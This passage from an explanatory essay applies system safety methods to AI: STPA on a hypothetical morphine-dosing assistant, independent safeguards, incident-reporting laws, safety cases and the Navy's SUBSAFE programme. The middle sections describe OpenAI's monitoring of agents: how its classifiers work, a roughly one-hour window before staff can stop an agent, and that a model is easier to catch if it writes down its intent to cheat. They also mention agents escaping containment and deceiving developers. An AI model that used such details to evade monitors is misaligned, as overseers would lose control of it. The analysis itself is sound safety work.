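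The larger disagreement is about disasters that have not happened yet. Safety engineers routinely study these. Before Bhopal, the surveyors at the Institute plant described a runaway reaction in a storage tank, and leaving it out because it was hypothetical would have been a mistake. Kroll and colleagues recommend exercises in which staff imagine that a project has failed and work out why. They are right that a vague fear of AI gives an engineer nothing to work on, but engineers can study a catastrophe caused by an AI agent in the same way if someone can say which state of the system would be dangerous and how the agent could reach it.

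The established concepts seem adequate to describe these risks. An agent with an open route to real systems is a hazard, and a fault shared by every copy of a model is a common cause of failure. The methods are less ready, particularly for predicting what a model will do in untested situations. Dobbe, who strongly favours using system safety for AI, says it would be naive to expect its methods to apply straightforwardly. He suggests they may help people decide whether to use AI for a task at all.

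## Safety practices that follow for AI systems

*Hazard analysis* is a structured search for the ways a system can reach a dangerous state. AECL did one for the Therac-25 but left out programming errors. In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, analysts start with a part and work out what would happen if it failed. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas built STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which instead starts with the losses people want to avoid and works back to the decisions that could cause them, so it can reveal dangers even when every part works as specified.

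### A dosing assistant, step by step

Suppose a children's ward uses an AI assistant to calculate morphine doses. The assistant reads a child's record and proposes a dose, a nurse approves or changes it, and a pump delivers it.

The analysts first list the possible losses: a child could die, be injured or be left in pain. Two hazards could lead to these losses. The pump may deliver more morphine than the child can safely take, or a child who needs morphine may get none. The analysts also draw a boundary around what the hospital can control, which includes the approval screen and the pump settings but not the developer's training of the model.

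They then map who or what controls each part of the process, and what information comes back.

| Controller | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Prescribes morphine | Nurse's reports |
| Assistant | Proposes a dose | Child's record |
| Nurse | Approves, changes or rejects the dose | Child's pain and breathing; pump display |
| Pump | Delivers the morphine | Its own flow sensor |

In the third step, the analysts take each action and ask when it would be unsafe. It might be missing when someone needs it, happen when it shouldn't, come too early or too late, or last for the wrong length of time. For the nurse's approval, two of the answers are:

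- The nurse approves a dose that the assistant calculated from the wrong weight, so the child gets too much.
- The nurse approves a dose too late, after a colleague has already given the child morphine by hand, so the child gets two doses.

The last step is to work out how each of these could come about. For the first, a clerk might enter a child's weight as 44 without a unit. The child weighs 44 pounds, or 20 kilograms, but the assistant reads the number as kilograms. At 0.1 milligrams of morphine per kilogram, the correct dose is

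20 × 0.1 = 2 mg

and the assistant proposes

44 × 0.1 = 4.4 mg

The nurse could easily miss this because 4.4 mg would be normal for an older child, the screen shows only the dose, and the assistant has been right all week.

A pump that blocks any dose above 0.1 mg per kilogram needs to get the weight from a separate source, such as a scale on the ward that reads only in kilograms. If the pump takes the weight from the same record, its limit also rises to 4.4 mg, and the overdose goes through. The nurse could also enter the scale's reading before seeing the proposal, much as some participants in Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's experiment had to make their own choice first.

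The second overdose can happen without any wrong data. The assistant calculates a dose at 14:00, the colleague gives morphine at 14:05, and the nurse approves the assistant's proposal at 14:15, but the colleague does not record the morphine until 14:30. This is a race condition like the one at Tyler, except that people take the place of some of the program's tasks. If the assistant checked the record again at 14:15, it would still miss the 14:05 dose. A drug cabinet that logs morphine as soon as someone takes it out could block the approval until the nurse has found out where the morphine went.

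A more accurate model would not have prevented either overdose.

### What happened when researchers tried STPA on AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether the method works for AI systems, to which people had seldom applied it. They chose three:

- A Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The lead author met the developer and data scientist once and relied mainly on a published paper.
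- A Canadian program that learns how much insulin a patient's pump should deliver, with nobody approving each dose. The lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.
- Image generators that artists use to make storyboards. Here the evidence came from eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including people who develop such models and artists who use them.

The four steps still applied, but the first needed the most adaptation. Rismani and colleagues added losses of things such as privacy and creativity to the usual deaths and injuries. They drew the boundaries around the work of developing and using a model rather than the model itself, because developers control the data and the design but not exactly what the model learns.

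They also found that an AI system can change roles. The sepsis model is supposed to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to act on its alarms, the model effectively controls them. The same would be true of the dosing assistant if managers demanded an explanation for every dose a nurse changed. And the study found that retraining, updates or new uses can change a system faster than anyone adapts its safeguards, a source of danger that STPA does not usually consider.

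The team produced a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and revised it after trying it out on graduate students. The sepsis case best illustrates its value, because an audit of the model alone might find acceptable accuracy even though a doctor who misunderstands an alarm could still order the wrong test.

This is good evidence that people can use STPA on AI, but not that using it prevents harm. The researchers who adapted the method also judged how well it worked, and they did not measure whether patients were safer. They compared STPA with an older method only on the image generators, where they found STPA more structured. None of the three systems was an AI agent. The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on who does the analysis, and suggest that several analysts work separately and compare their lists.

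### Safeguards outside the model

A safeguard is independent of a model if it still works when the model is wrong or takes steps to bypass it. The scale and the drug cabinet meet this definition, but an instruction telling the assistant to double-check weights does not. The strongest evidence for independent safeguards is still the Therac-20 in Chicago, where separate circuits made the Tyler fault harmless.

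Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has moved in this direction by isolating untrusted code more strictly, tightening network restrictions and removing shared services that agents might exploit, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, goes further and argues that the most advanced models should train with no live internet access. OpenAI now runs these models in virtual machines, on clusters with no internet connection, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is a sensible way to test barriers against systems that search for weaknesses, though OpenAI is assessing its own safeguards.

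OpenAI also monitors its models, but monitoring is less independent than a network barrier. Its classifiers check a model's internal activity at every *token* (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that a model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat. The monitoring's effectiveness therefore depends partly on what the model writes, while a missing network connection stops the model whatever it writes.

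Monitoring takes time to stop an agent. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone stops it. In July, OpenAI's agents exchanged roughly 500 messages and files an hour.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and the tighter security has delayed research. Managers at Bhopal and Uber cut spending or staff under similar pressure, so OpenAI will find these protections harder to maintain after a year or two without an incident.

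Safeguards can have faults too. Leveson thinks many, perhaps most, of the faults in working software are in the error-handling routines. These routines seldom run, so their faults stay hidden. She suggests writing them first, so that they get the most use during development.

### Who must report what

The Therac-25 clinics had no duty to report injuries, and AECL did not connect the reports it received. New AI laws are meant to get similar information to a regulator sooner. The table lists the main duties as of December 2026.

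| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
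| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | Serious incidents and possible remedies | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Since 1 January 2026 |
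| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

*Frontier models* are the most advanced general-purpose models. California's law defines them by the amount of computing power used in training. For general-purpose models in the EU, a voluntary code of practice defines reporting incidents "without undue delay" as reporting them within 2 to 15 days, with a limit of 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

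The deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident or establishes what happened, not when the incident occurs. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit only if it had discovered the access in the last days of August. Such a deadline would not have shortened the weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed the access.

The definitions in an incident-reporting law matter more than its deadlines. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A breach like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody and began in a cyber test, does not clearly meet either definition. Yet even in the 1980s,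 American makers of medical devices had to report malfunctions that could cause a death or serious injury. An AI law without a similar rule will fail to cover many near misses.

The EU rules address one reporting gap from the Therac-25 case. Once the high-risk rules apply, an organisation that uses a high-risk system will have to report serious incidents to both the provider and the authorities. SB 53, by contrast, puts its duties on developers.

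Companies are already writing procedures for these laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses California's law and the EU's, and applies mainly to OpenAI's released models. It also applies to internal models when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. That exception is important because an unreleased research model did most of the damage in July.

It is too early to know whether the laws prevent accidents. A reporting deadline for the company is of little use if the engineer who saw the problem is afraid to mention it. Kroll and colleagues point to aviation and medicine, where protected reporting systems make it safer for staff to reveal a hazard.

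### Safety cases and outside audit

A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries and stresses that such an argument applies to a given context. The hospital with the dosing assistant might claim that no child on its ward will receive more than a safe dose of morphine. It would divide this claim into smaller ones, for example that the pump refuses any dose above the limit for the child's measured weight, and support each with tests.

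A critic can then challenge specific parts of the argument by asking whether anyone tested the pump with a faulty scale, whether the tests took place on an adult ward, and whether the evidence still applies after last month's update to the model. AECL could not have defended its claim that it had made the Therac-25 100,000 times safer against questions like these.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper argues that these documents would ideally be full safety cases, but that they probably cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of ability.

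Safety cases usually concern whether to put a system into use, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during training and testing, before any release. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review at each stage of development. Seven weeks is a short time to meet a standard it had described as aspirational, so the first cases are probably closer to the structured documents than to what an aviation regulator would accept.

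The reviewers in this process answer to OpenAI or to the foundation that oversees it. An outside auditor has less reason to want the project finished, but needs the power to ask for records the company would rather not show. METR lacked that power in August, when OpenAI chose which weeks METR's investigators would examine. Compulsory audits, the subject of Illinois Senate Bill 315, could be undermined by the same weakness if companies could choose both the auditor and the evidence.

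### What SUBSAFE shows

The US Navy's SUBSAFE program is the best evidence that strict documentation and independent checks can prevent accidents. The Navy created it in June 1963, two months after the submarine USS *Thresher* sank with 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress that the Navy's best guess was that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

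The shipyard had already seen signs of trouble. It had tested 145 of the *Thresher*'s 3,000 or so joints of this type and found that 14 per cent were substandard. For the whole submarine, this implied about

0.14 × 3,000 = 420 weak joints

but the yard was inspecting only as many as it could without delaying the vessel. The Naval Sea Systems Command, NAVSEA, quotes Sullivan on how to treat near misses: "you have to actually pick them apart and find the rest".

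SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery, but it is very strict within that scope. Workers sign a record of the materials, work and tests, and the Navy will not certify the submarine without it, even if they did the job well. Auditors inspect a sample of the equipment as well as the documents. Separate offices set the technical requirements, manage the budget and schedule, and run the audits, so a manager who is running late cannot waive a requirement.

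Certification also has to be maintained after repairs. Anyone who works on a certified system must document that it is fully restored before the submarine returns to unrestricted service. A similar rule would have required OpenAI in July to show that its rebuilt package service could contain the agents before restarting the tests.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost one, the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

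An article from the U.S. Naval Institute helps explain why Kroll and colleagues count the *Scorpion* as a SUBSAFE loss and Leveson does not. The *Scorpion* was in dry dock when the programme began. Workers inspected its hull and replaced many welds, but the Navy postponed installing emergency shutoff valves. The Navy also considered a temporary system for emptying the ballast tanks unsuitable and disconnected it.

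The 1967 overhaul was supposed to complete the work. By then the programme had cost more than $500 million, and the average submarine was spending about 40 per cent of its time in reconditioning. The Navy gave the *Scorpion* a cheaper, reduced overhaul instead and did not expect to certify it fully until 1974. Until then, it limited the submarine to a depth of 500 feet instead of 700. According to the Congressional Record (1999), leaking valves later reduced this to 300 feet.

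The *Scorpion* was therefore subject to SUBSAFE's restrictions but never certified. Leveson's count of no losses is correct if "SUBSAFE submarine" means a certified one. Kroll and colleagues are right that the Navy had put off safety work to get the vessel back to sea, but nobody has shown that this sank it. Investigators considered a torpedo, an exploding battery and flooding through the rubbish-disposal unit but could not settle on one, and NAVSEA says the reasons for the loss are unknown. Sullivan's statement to Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss also goes too far, because the missing valves and ballast system might have saved the crew if the cause was flooding near the surface.

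It seems fairer to count the *Scorpion* when judging the programme. Postponing certification was part of how the Navy ran SUBSAFE in practice, and leaving out submarines whose certification was postponed makes the record look better. Even with the *Scorpion* counted, the drop from 13 losses to one is too large to dismiss. Better designs and training must explain some of it, since the earlier figure includes submarines from the First World War.

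AI developers could copy the programme most closely where their aim is equally narrow. For example, someone can check and sign for the claim that agents in a test cannot reach the internet. It is much harder to imagine what the signed record would contain for the claim that a model will not deceive its users.

### The risk of paperwork

The main objection to all four practices is that they can turn into paperwork. Kroll and colleagues warn of "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from Michael Power, who studies auditing. They think a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none, because it can hide a growing risk. They also describe organisations that produce the minimum a rule requires and change nothing else.

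Leveson adds that a company may stop improving safety once it has met a standard, and that companies often help write the standards. She would keep specific techniques, presumably including STPA, out of standards because techniques go out of date.

Even in SUBSAFE, the Navy found in the mid-1980s that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat requirements as goals. This supports the objection, but how the Navy found out is also the best reply to it. Audits by a new independent safety office had found discrepancies, and a group of senior experts then visited submarine facilities to see how people were working. They caught the problem before any certified submarine was lost. The records alone would probably not have revealed it, because the people who had grown careless were filling them in.

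Kroll and colleagues reply that documents are useful when people use them to make decisions, or when they inform an outsider who can act. Appointing a devil's advocate is not enough, because in experiments on team decisions the role has little effect if the others see it as a formality. An organisation has to agree in advance which concerns will stop the work, so that staff do not have to argue the case each time. OpenAI, for example, has a rule that staff should pause work when they cannot quickly dismiss a serious alert.

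One way to tell a working safety process from a ritual is to look for decisions it has changed. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That decision was costly, but outsiders cannot tell whether a safety case played any part in it. The hospital's safety case for its dosing assistant could be accurate on every page and still be a ritual, for instance if managers had fixed the opening date before anyone tested the pump.
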